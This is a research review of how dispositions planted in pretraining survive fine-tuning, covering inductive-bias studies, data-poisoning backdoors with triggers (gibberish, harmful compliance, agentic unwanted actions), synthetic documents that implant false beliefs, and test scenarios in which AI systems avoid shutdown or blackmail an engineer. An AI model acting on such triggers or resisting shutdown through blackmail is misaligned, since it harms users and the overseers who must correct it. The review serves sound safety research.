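The billion-word models switched rules when at most 30 sentences in 10,000 contradicted the surface rule. The remaining sentences fitted both rules, so in the selection model they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't affect the choice. This is good evidence that the amount of contradicting data can matter far more than the size of the fine-tuning set.

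More pretraining made the override easier here because the surface preference was strongest in the models with the least pretraining, and further pretraining weakened it. The experiment therefore measures how pretraining and fine-tuning together counteract an early tendency. It can't show whether a disposition that pretraining itself instils becomes harder to override as pretraining increases.

The experiment separates disposition from skill unusually well. In control tasks with only one usable feature, nearly all the models learned the linguistic features, except for two features on which models trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. Most of the models could therefore detect the linguistic features long before they had any tendency to rely on them.

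The number of inoculating examples a model needs also depends on the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length even without inoculation, but capitalisation was hard to displace. When the choice was between irregular past-tense verbs and capitalised titles, the 100-million-word and billion-word models needed 1% inoculating examples to follow the verbs reliably, while the 30-billion-word model needed 0.1%, or ten sentences. Factors other than pretraining volume also matter. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on a competition to train language models on small corpora, reports mostly negative scores on the same tasks. But one entry with a modified architecture, ELC-BERT, had high positive scores on average, sometimes well above those of the much larger Llama 2.

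### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) may help explain why capitalisation is so much harder to displace than sentence length. It proposes that a feature's influence after fine-tuning depends on how easily the model can pick the feature out after pretraining, which the paper calls extractability, and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for relying on it.

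Extractability is measured by training a classifier to detect a feature on successively larger blocks of data. Before the classifier trains on each new block, its predictions are used to compute how many bits it would take to encode the block's labels. The total across blocks is the feature's minimum description length (MDL), which is low if the classifier learns the feature quickly. Relative extractability is the MDL of the misleading feature divided by that of the correct one, so it is above 1 when the correct feature is easier to extract. Evidence is the share of training examples in which the misleading feature appears without the correct one.

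The first test of the rule used a small network with no pretraining, which had to classify lists of ten numbers. The misleading feature was the presence of the number 2. When the correct feature was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the 200,000 training lists removed the errors. When the correct feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which took about a thousand times as many bits to encode, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the training set.

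Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. Each pair had a correct feature and a misleading one that usually went with grammatical sentences in the training set. Counterexamples had only the misleading feature. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has a singular noun just before the verb but is ungrammatical. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that brought nearly perfect performance. Models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the correct feature was easier to extract relative to the misleading one, and for some of the easiest they needed none. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

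This would explain how a model can detect a feature without relying on it, since a feature can be learnable on its own but slower to learn than a competing feature. But the results are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not established cause. The correlation is also weakest for GPT-2, the closest of these models to a modern chat model.

The rule implies that if a model sees an assistant correct users only about geography, and the topic is easier to pick out than the mistake, thousands more geography examples won't make it correct mistakes about other topics.

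Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the rule under RL in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing a positive continuation of a film review when the prompt contained the correct feature and a negative one when it didn't. When the correct feature was easiest to extract, the model learned to ignore the misleading feature without any counterexamples. For three progressively harder features, it needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the prompts.

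The ordering fits the rule, but the results are less clear than those from SFT. When the correct feature appeared alone, most of the models still did badly, so they had learned to ignore the misleading feature without learning the correct one. In the 50% case, reward also fell sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write negative text every time. They also discarded runs that did not earn high reward on prompts with neither feature.

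*Echo Chamber* (2025) studies RL with a different kind of known prior. It trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer data. RL then amplified one pattern from the pretraining mixture and made the others collapse.

### Wrappers around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to the mechanism behind an old behaviour when fine-tuning changes that behaviour, which can't be determined from the behaviour alone. They pretrained small transformers to count whichever letter the prompt named, among other tasks. That letter was b in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, depending on the model, and a was always the most common. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b, using data in which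 some or all of the strings had exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one.

When b had been the target in only 0.1% of the examples, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. When the share was larger, models learned to count b properly, even if most but not all of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut. As in the extractability experiments, the model relied on whatever pretraining had made most available.

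The ability to count a's had mostly survived. In the models that took the shortcut, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored it, at least when they had been fine-tuned at a low learning rate. A probe could still read the number of a's from the network's activity. Jain and colleagues call the small added piece a wrapper, which changes what the model does with an old ability but leaves the ability nearly intact.

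The models were also trained to count *a* again. Those that had often counted *b* in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A control model that had never counted *a* took 4,500 steps and needed the higher of two learning rates. Compared with the control, the first group had a large head start and the second a fairly modest one.

A test on short children's stories supports the same conclusion. After being fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists, one model included them in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control that had never seen twists in pretraining. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists raised the rate to 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control. These figures are rough, because nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests samples of only about 16 stories.

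Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a pretrained ability. However, they fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and probe accuracy did drop in one setting, when they used the higher of these rates on a model that had rarely counted b during pretraining.

### Suppression and erasure on different clocks

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned for long enough to see both suppression and erasure. Their pretraining data came from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that produces sequences of 16 tokens. It starts with one symbol and expands each symbol into two, four times over. There are 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each can expand in six equally likely ways. These six expansions are synonyms, because they all stand for the same symbol one level up.

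Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol at every level, leaving about 344 million of the original 11 trillion possible sequences. The prior is known exactly because a model that has learned the full grammar uses a deleted rule half the time. They then fine-tuned on sequences from the reduced grammar, without explicitly penalizing use of the deleted rules.

They tracked two quantities:

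- **Generation.** The model writes thousands of sequences, a program works out which rule produced each part, and the result is the share of deleted rules at each level.
- **Representation.** The researchers take a sequence that uses only surviving rules and replace one expansion with a deleted synonym. They then compare the network's internal activity on the two versions. A similarity near 1 means that the network still treats the deleted expansion as equivalent. As a reference, they also measure the similarity after substituting a symbol with a different meaning.

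The use of deleted rules fell from half to nearly zero early in fine-tuning and stayed low. The similarity remained close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model could still interpret deleted rules in a prompt and predict what came next, but it almost never wrote them itself, even when they made up half the rules in the prompt.

Fine-tuning suppressed the rules that produce neighbouring tokens first and those at the top of the hierarchy last. The time needed grew as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three kept, the top level takes about five times as long as the bottom. Luo and colleagues suggest that deleting a higher rule changes the probability of any particular next token less, which shrinks the prediction gap that drives each gradient step. They can justify this argument only for the lowest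 level, so for the others the formula is an observed pattern.

Pretraining slows down much more than fine-tuning at deeper levels of the grammar. The fourth level takes about 36 times as much data to learn as the second, but only about three times as many steps to suppress. Fine-tuning can reuse the hierarchy that pretraining built, which helps explain why so little data can change behaviour.

### Why the learning rate matters twice

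With Adam, a parameter that the data keeps pushing in one direction moves about ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

steady push: t ≈ d/η  random drift: t ≈ (d/η)²

At a learning rate of 0.0001, covering a distance of 0.01 takes 100 steps with a steady push and 10,000 with random drift. Halving the learning rate doubles the first number to 200 and quadruples the second to 40,000.

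Luo and colleagues found this pattern at three learning rates (η) spanning a factor of ten. Suppression time was proportional to 1/η and erasure time to 1/η². Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data steadily pushes the model away from using the deleted rules but has no consistent effect on the representations behind them, which slowly degrade as noise from the random choice of training examples accumulates.

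Two further experiments support this. The first changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression can't have been the cause. The second added a pull towards the pretrained weights, which delayed the decay or, when strong enough, prevented it. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights towards zero, made the representations decay sooner when it was strong enough. Neither the pull nor weight decay changed how fast the behaviour disappeared.

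On this account, if the learning rate is ten times lower, suppressing a behaviour takes ten times as many steps, and erasing the representations that support it takes a hundred times as many. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is therefore especially likely to end with the behaviour gone but the representations intact. Jain and colleagues' wrappers look like models at this intermediate stage.

### Relearning, and a test on real languages

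Luo and colleagues tested how recoverable the deleted rules were by taking models from various points in fine-tuning and training them on the full grammar again. Models from the intermediate stage relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. Models from the end of fine-tuning relearned only the top level faster than a new network, and took longer than a new network on the other three.

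Relearning began to slow before the representations began to decay, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, which left more suppression to undo. At the lowest level, relearning was always slower than learning from scratch. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove erasure, which also matters for tests of whether large models have lost particular facts. These relearning results come from a single grammar and network.

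The bilingual experiment uses natural text. A model with 34 million parameters was pretrained on 3.28 billion tokens of documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned on English alone. French had almost vanished from its output before step 100, by which point the model had processed about 3.3 million tokens of English, a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining. Its ability to distinguish a coherent French sentence from a shuffled one began to fade only after that step.

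When Luo and colleagues brought French back into the training data at step 100, the model recovered it almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it took a model that had only seen English. The model had therefore forgotten much of its French after about 1% as many tokens as pretraining had used. The gap between the two timescales is much narrower than in the artificial grammar. English and Turkish, which have less structure in common, gave similar results.

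### The same data in a different order

Knowing the prior isn't enough to predict the outcome if the order of the pretraining data also matters. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of small transformers on invented personal profiles with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". In one group, 40% of the pretraining profiles broke the rules throughout, while in the other the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, for about the same total. They then fine-tuned both groups only on profiles that followed the rules.

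Rule-breaking fell nearly to zero in the profiles that the models wrote freely, with almost no difference between the groups. Bruijns and colleagues then used prompts that gave a name, such as Bob, and stopped just before the job. The models that had seen a constant 40% still gave more probability to rule-breaking answers on these prompts. A simple tally predicts no difference between the groups. An account based only on recency predicts the opposite difference, because the other group had seen mostly rule-breaking data just before fine-tuning.

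Bruijns and colleagues found that the models with the rising share relied more on a direct link, in the first layer, from the answer position back to the name. They attribute this to the models learning the rules early, before most of the exceptions arrived, which kept rules and exceptions more separate inside the network and so easier to change independently. The free-writing test detected none of this, so whether a disposition counts as overridden in the weakest sense can depend on which of two reasonable tests a researcher uses.

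### From small models to chat models

The absolute numbers in these experiments don't transfer to assistants. Thirty inoculating sentences were enough to change how an encoder used grammar to choose between two labels, but changing how an assistant treats a mistaken user across thousands of topics is a very different task. The encoder doesn't hold conversations or have a persona, and its largest version was trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Olmo 3.

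Its smooth relation between pretraining volume and preference may not hold at larger scales either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) continued pretraining an intermediate 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. On randomly chosen data, the model kept switching between matching patterns and generalising on a test of successive answers. Its behaviour became stable when the data was selected to favour one or the other. A preference measured at the end of pretraining could therefore depend partly on when pretraining stopped.

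Some evidence suggests that strong preferences between features persist in larger models. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models 16 ambiguous examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. When the intended feature was the less obvious one, an instruction-tuned version used it 30.5% of the time. Making some of the examples unambiguous raised this only to 51.6%, and adding explanations to ambiguous examples raised it to 64.3%. But examples in a prompt don't change any weights, so these figures are weak evidence of how much fine-tuning the same change would take.

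The artificial grammar experiments are limited in a different way, because deleting rules narrows what a model does without teaching it anything new, while most overrides in chat models replace one behaviour with another. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the models adjusted quickly at first and then took much longer to relearn the structure from that level up. Their main experiments also use only SFT, so they leave open how preference training or RL would affect the two timescales.

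The relation between learning rate and time is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how Adam works and not from the particular grammar. But when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single formatting style, they saw a similar separation only in some cases.

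## Dispositions planted during pretraining and followed through post-training

Researchers can afford to train hundreds of models only when the models are small. With models of a billion parameters or more, they usually control just one part of the prior. They train one model on an ordinary pretraining corpus with added text that carries a known disposition, train a matching model without that text, and give both the same post-training. They compare the two models before post-training to measure what the text planted, and again afterwards to measure how much of it remains.

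### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues planted expectations about how AI systems act. Each of their test questions gives an AI system two options, one of which is a misaligned action that is useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current system's. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system makes the aligned choice in a similar situation, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents include news reports, research papers, textbook chapters and plot summaries. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, have no matching documents and test whether the effect spreads.

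Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, including the two behind the earlier figures of 34% and 9%. One trained on the ordinary corpus. Another trained on the same corpus after a keyword filter replaced the 8 to 9% of documents that discussed AI or hostile machines. The other two trained on the ordinary corpus plus extra documents, aligned for one model and misaligned for the other, in both pretraining and midtraining. All four then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the article-based questions.

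| Pretraining corpus | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| With misaligned documents | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| With aligned documents | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The middle column is the fairest comparison with the first, because the prompts used before post-training also told the model that it was an AI. By that comparison, post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate by 4 points, and the longer instruction accounted for the rest of the fall to 34%. The gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned documents shrank from 36 points to 29, or to 24 with the longer instruction. So four billion tokens of SFT, followed by DPO, removed only a fifth to a third of the planted difference.

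The aligned documents also lowered the misaligned rate on the textbook questions, to 6% before post-training, compared with 40% for the ordinary model. We would expect a disposition to spread to new situations in this way. The misaligned documents raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions but left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

### Why misaligned documents left a better-behaved model

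The model trained on misaligned documents was more misaligned than the ordinary model at first, but much less misaligned after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, and they cite work on toxic language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to pretraining made models more toxic at first, but several detoxification methods then worked better on them. The benefit can shrink if pretraining contains too much toxic text.

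The idea fits the extractability experiments, in which models needed fewer examples to learn a rule when the feature behind it was easy to detect. A model trained on many accounts of scheming AI systems may represent scheming distinctly. Examples of refusing toxic requests could then count as evidence against a whole misaligned character, even though they never mention scheming. A model pretrained on ordinary data might not link the two. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

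Two other results complicate this finding. The misaligned rate began to fall before post-training, dropping substantially during roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no explanation for this drop. Also, models trained on misaligned documents only late in training still had a higher misaligned rate than the ordinary model after post-training. Because Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, some of the asymmetry could be due to chance.

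### What the multiple-choice questions can show

The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Some of its apparent misalignment may therefore come from failing to distinguish the two options. If so, any training that helps a model tell them apart could make later safety training more effective. The misaligned documents may have helped in this way, because they explain both why the AI system acted badly and why it rejected the alternative.

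The questions do detect real changes in behaviour, since the misaligned rate rose sharply when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models to give harmful advice. But choosing a letter in a one-turn scenario is very different from carrying out a long task with tools, and models of this size can't do such tasks well enough to be tested on them.

Results from existing models also suggest caution about how much depends on pretraining. Under the longer instruction, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned option on 8% of the article questions, Olmo 3 7B on 13% and Llama 2 7B on 19%. OLMo 2 did about as well as the model with aligned documents, even though no such documents were planted in its training data, so a low rate evidently doesn't require them to be planted. The cause of its low rate is unclear, because its pretraining data and post-training both differ from those of Tice and colleagues' models.

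### Post-training data that leaves a disposition alone

Safety examples made up at most about a tenth of either post-training dataset, and their topics differed from those of the test questions. Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the slight rise from 9% to 12% in the model with aligned documents.

Other tests on the same models support the idea that the relevance of fine-tuning data matters more than its volume. Post-training removed most of the differences that pretraining had produced on a personality questionnaire covering manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Ordinary chat data may bear more directly on those traits, since a courteous answer is evidence that the speaker isn't callous.

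Tice and colleagues tested durability by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels, which is evidence against elasticity, at least when the further training is largely unrelated to the disposition.

The pretrained disposition survived billions of tokens of mostly irrelevant data, but narrow datasets that contradicted it overrode it. Tice and colleagues used low-rank updates to fine-tune all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining corpora consistently protected against this.

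Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, varied the amount of safety data directly. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They inserted a first-person comment into about a tenth of the documents, judging the preceding text by a written constitution, or list of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the corpus. For SFT, they used 300,000 conversations with answers written in the same voice. On moral dilemmas that neither stage had targeted, the model with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model without them.

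Minder and colleagues then varied the safety share of the SFT data from 0 to 60% (180,000 conversations) while keeping the total fixed. The safety prompts came from two of the collections that Tice and colleagues had used. Resistance to harmful requests improved sharply with the first few thousand safety examples and only modestly beyond 5%. Choices in the dilemmas hardly changed at any share. This is more direct evidence for the mismatch explanation, because the same added data changed the behaviour it demonstrated but barely affected another.

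However, ordinary post-training can prevent a planted disposition from appearing. When Minder and colleagues kept the SFT prompts but used the original datasets' answers, most of the advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. The planted values belonged to a particular persona, and the model apparently needed answers in that persona's style to connect the persona with the assistant. Tice and colleagues' documents describe AI systems in general, which may be why their effect carried over without matching data.

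Once the connection existed, the model could draw on values that SFT had left out. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a given article of the constitution. The model still cited that article 21% as often as after the full SFT, while a model without the pretraining comments never cited it.

They also tested durability by fine-tuning the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model got worse at following the constitution and at choosing well in the dilemmas, but the models with comments from the start still did better than the others. Refusals were more fragile, and on one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples kept it at about 2%.

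Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't teach a model values it didn't learn in pretraining. That claim is broader than their experiments support, which used one kind of SFT on at most 300,000 short conversations and no RL. They also measured values by the probabilities of fixed options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

### Planted preferences and triggered behaviours

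Security researchers run similar experiments because an outsider might be able to plant a behaviour in a future model by posting text on the web. Many of the behaviours they study appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called a trigger.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow such behaviours from pretraining through SFT and DPO. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted dialogues. Separate models learned one of four behaviours:

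| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measurable after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, even at 0.001% of the corpus |
| Repeating the text of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product or a false comparison | No | Yes |

Gibberish survived best, appearing on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The only behaviour that didn't measurably survive was the one that safety training directly opposed. In other work, by contrast, triggered behaviours planted by fine-tuning could survive safety training.

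The failed case is weak evidence of a complete override, though. When the trigger was present, the affected models often wrote incoherent text, so the planted data had left some trace. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn coherent compliance. They also counted a behaviour as persistent if it differed measurably from that of an unaltered model, which is a lenient standard. They found no clear effect of model size, except that prompt repetition was stronger in larger models.

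### Two opposite trends with size

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much of a brand preference SFT removes at different sizes. For each of three pairs of rival brands, such as Citroën and Renault, they planted dialogues favouring one brand. The test compares two answers that are identical except that the brand names are swapped, and records which one the model assigns a higher probability. A model with no preference scores about 50%.

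They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then gave them all the same chat and safety SFT, which contained none of the planted dialogues. The table shows how much the planted text raised each model's score over that of a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Rise before SFT (0.1% of corpus) | Rise after SFT | Share surviving | Share surviving when planted text was 0.01% |
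|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% | 58% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 33% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 19% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 15% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 18% |

Before SFT, the preference was about equally strong at every model size when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, so the decline isn't a result of larger models learning it less well. Although the largest model had seen about 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest, the same SFT removed more of its preference.

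The overall decline is better supported than the exact percentages. Each brand pair had only 20 held-out comparisons, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points probably means little. Graf and colleagues also used the same SFT learning rate for all model sizes. A given rate tends to change a wide network's outputs more than a narrow one's, so the larger models may have lost more of the preference simply because SFT changed them more.

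Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a triggered behaviour. They planted text in a 100-billion-token corpus to train agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to take an unwanted action when a certain cue appeared in the input. The planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, and the SFT, DPO and RL that followed contained none of it. After post-training, a cue that can occur naturally triggered the action on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. An artificial cue that doesn't occur in ordinary text triggered it on 2%, 4% and 10.5% of prompts, respectively.

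These percentages aren't comparable with Graf and colleagues' because Hu and colleagues count a prompt if the action appears in at least one of 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance on each attempt, a score of 13% would correspond to about 0.4% per attempt, and 93% to about 8%. A model could therefore score 93% while behaving normally more than nine times in ten. Graf and colleagues' test, by contrast, can miss a preference that remains but has become too weak to change which answer is more probable.

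Hu and colleagues' figures also combine learning with retention. The action seldom appeared before SFT, because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test, so there is no baseline for measuring how much of the behaviour SFT removed. Larger models may have learned the behaviour more firmly during pretraining without retaining it any better. Retention can be measured from the end of SFT onwards. With the natural cue, the largest model scored 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL, so preference training and RL on unrelated data left the behaviour almost unchanged.

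The planted texts also differed greatly. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short dialogues for each brand pair. Each dialogue was about 50 tokens long, so at the 0.1% rate the largest model would have seen each one roughly 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues used documents on thousands of topics. They found that prose describing the behaviour usually had a much stronger effect after post-training than sample conversations showing it. They suggest that ordinary chat training can overwrite a pattern of response more easily than it can overwrite a belief about what a situation calls for. This might explain why so little of Graf and colleagues' planted preference survived in the larger models. It doesn't explain the opposite trends with model size, because Hu and colleagues report that the effect rose with size for both kinds of text.

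A third result on scale, from Minder and colleagues' experiments, varies both model size and the amount of training data. The advantage on moral dilemmas was about 2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 18 points for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Again, the larger advantage could reflect better learning in pretraining rather than greater resistance to post-training.

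Together, the results don't support a general rule that planted dispositions are harder, or easier, to remove from larger models. Graf and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of what SFT removes, but they tested a narrow preference in models no larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

### How much text it takes to plant a behaviour

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how the amount of planted text needed changes with scale. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. In the main runs, 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest corpus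 and 0.00016% in the largest. A hundred documents weren't enough. They trained each configuration three times, which makes this result more reliable than most in this area.

The counting model can accommodate this if it treats prompts with the trigger as a separate kind of situation with its own tally. Ordinary documents then add nothing to that tally, however many there are. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many planted examples a model needed.

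Graf and colleagues' data suggest that something similar may hold for a preference without a trigger. Their 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 tokens of planted text (0.01% of its pretraining data), and their 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 (0.001%). Before SFT, the preference rose by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger, which was trained on 11 times as much text overall. After SFT, the rises were 5.5 and 1.5 points. In this comparison, similar amounts of planted text produced similar rises in the two models, but SFT removed a much larger share of the rise in the larger one.

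The number of documents needed to plant a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to remove it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their behaviours survive realistic post-training, but in a separate experiment they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text after it had learned to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The behaviour slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps. The rate depended on how they had spread the planted examples across batches, although every version started with nearly perfect success.

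### Whether fine-tuning has to meet the behaviour

A natural explanation for the opposite trends, though at best partly right, is that ordinary fine-tuning data constantly involves a general preference but never contains a rare trigger. Nothing in the data would then counteract the triggered behaviour, and larger models could keep whatever they had learned.

Zhang and colleagues' SFT and DPO data never contained their trigger, but safety training removed measurable compliance with harmful requests. The data included similar requests, and refusals learned without the trigger evidently carried over to prompts that included it. Gibberish responses to the same kind of trigger persisted, perhaps because the model learned no alternative from ordinary examples. A trigger's absence from the fine-tuning data therefore gives a planted disposition only limited protection when the rest of the prompt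 resembles that data.

The slow decay that Souly and colleagues found is a second difficulty, because the behaviour weakened even though the clean text contained no triggers. The noise-driven decay that Luo and colleagues found with their artificial grammar may explain this. Similarly, Graf and colleagues' chat data probably contained few comparisons of Citroën with Renault, but SFT still removed most of that preference from the larger models.

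In Hu and colleagues' experiments, behaviour tied to a natural cue survived fine-tuning far better than behaviour tied to an artificial one at every model size. This seems to count directly against the idea that fine-tuning weakens behaviours whose cues appear in its data, since a natural cue is more likely to appear there. But the comparison doesn't establish that the natural cue was in the fine-tuning data, and that cue may also have been easier to learn. The cue's position in the prompt seems to have mattered less. When Hu and colleagues moved the artificial cue to random positions, the largest model scored 12.5% after RL, close to the original 10.5%.

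The explanation also gives no obvious reason to expect a trend with model size, since a rare trigger is equally absent from the fine-tuning data of small and large models. To separate the effect of a trigger from the effect of size, researchers would have to plant the same preference with and without a trigger, match its strength before SFT, and use the same measure on models of several sizes.

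## Documents added late in pretraining

Instilling a disposition from the start of pretraining takes a full pretraining run for each version a researcher wants to try. Training an existing model a little further on documents written to instill the disposition takes far less compute. Anthropic now does this with the Claude models it releases. A few hundred million tokens of such text can change what a model says it believes and values, but researchers disagree about how much of the change lasts through later training.

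### How synthetic document training works

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The researchers first write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. A language model extracts key facts from it. For each fact, the model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbook chapters, then generates specific ideas for each kind and writes several documents per idea. It then criticises and revises each document. The finished documents take the claim for granted, as a real article would. The researchers then train the model under study on them as plain text, with no user or assistant turns. To implant a value, the researchers describe a world in which AI systems hold that value, and the other steps stay the same.

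In midtraining proper, the model is trained on the documents before post-training. Because post-training is expensive, many experiments, including those of Wang and colleagues, instead train a finished chat model on the documents and do no post-training afterward. These experiments can measure whether documents implant a belief, but not whether the belief survives post-training.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refine this method by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag that is excluded from the loss. Without these steps, the implanted fact tends to appear in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

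### Plausibility and the amount of text

Wang and colleagues used 40,000 documents per belief in their main experiments. Some of the false claims were about events after the model's training data ended, some were about earlier events, and some were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In their strictest test, the model is given the true and false accounts together and has to choose the correct one. Belief in the false account, measured this way, fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. After training on the gravity documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when given both accounts.

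Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, again with 40,000 documents each. Most of the beliefs held up when a second model argued against them for four turns and when a system prompt stated that the model had just been trained on something false, but the egregiously false ones were fragile. When the researchers instead stated the claims in a system prompt, the model often abandoned them under pressure.

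Tests of the model's internal activity gave less favourable results. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false facts they hadn't been trained on, missing only several events from around the model's training cutoff. So for most of the implanted beliefs, the training seems to have suppressed the original knowledge but left some trace of it.

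Models adopt plausible claims from documents more readily than implausible ones, which is an early sign that documents add beliefs more easily than they override them. An implausible claim, such as a false law of gravity, conflicts with much of what the model has already read, while a claim about an event after the training data ends conflicts with none of it.

Forty thousand documents may be more than most beliefs need. Jose and Stastny (2026) note in *Shallow Beliefs* that Slocum and colleagues implanted robust beliefs with as few as 5 million tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models on one fact each, using 10,000 documents per model. It also trained a model to believe whatever facts its prompt contained, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained model dropped its beliefs when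 a user pushed back over several turns.

### Values that last and values that fade

The most favourable results for durability come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They believe Claude 4 blackmailed the engineer mainly because its safety training was almost entirely chat, so when acting as an agent it fell back on how AI systems behave in pretraining text. In support of this, they found that a related kind of sabotage was much more common when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

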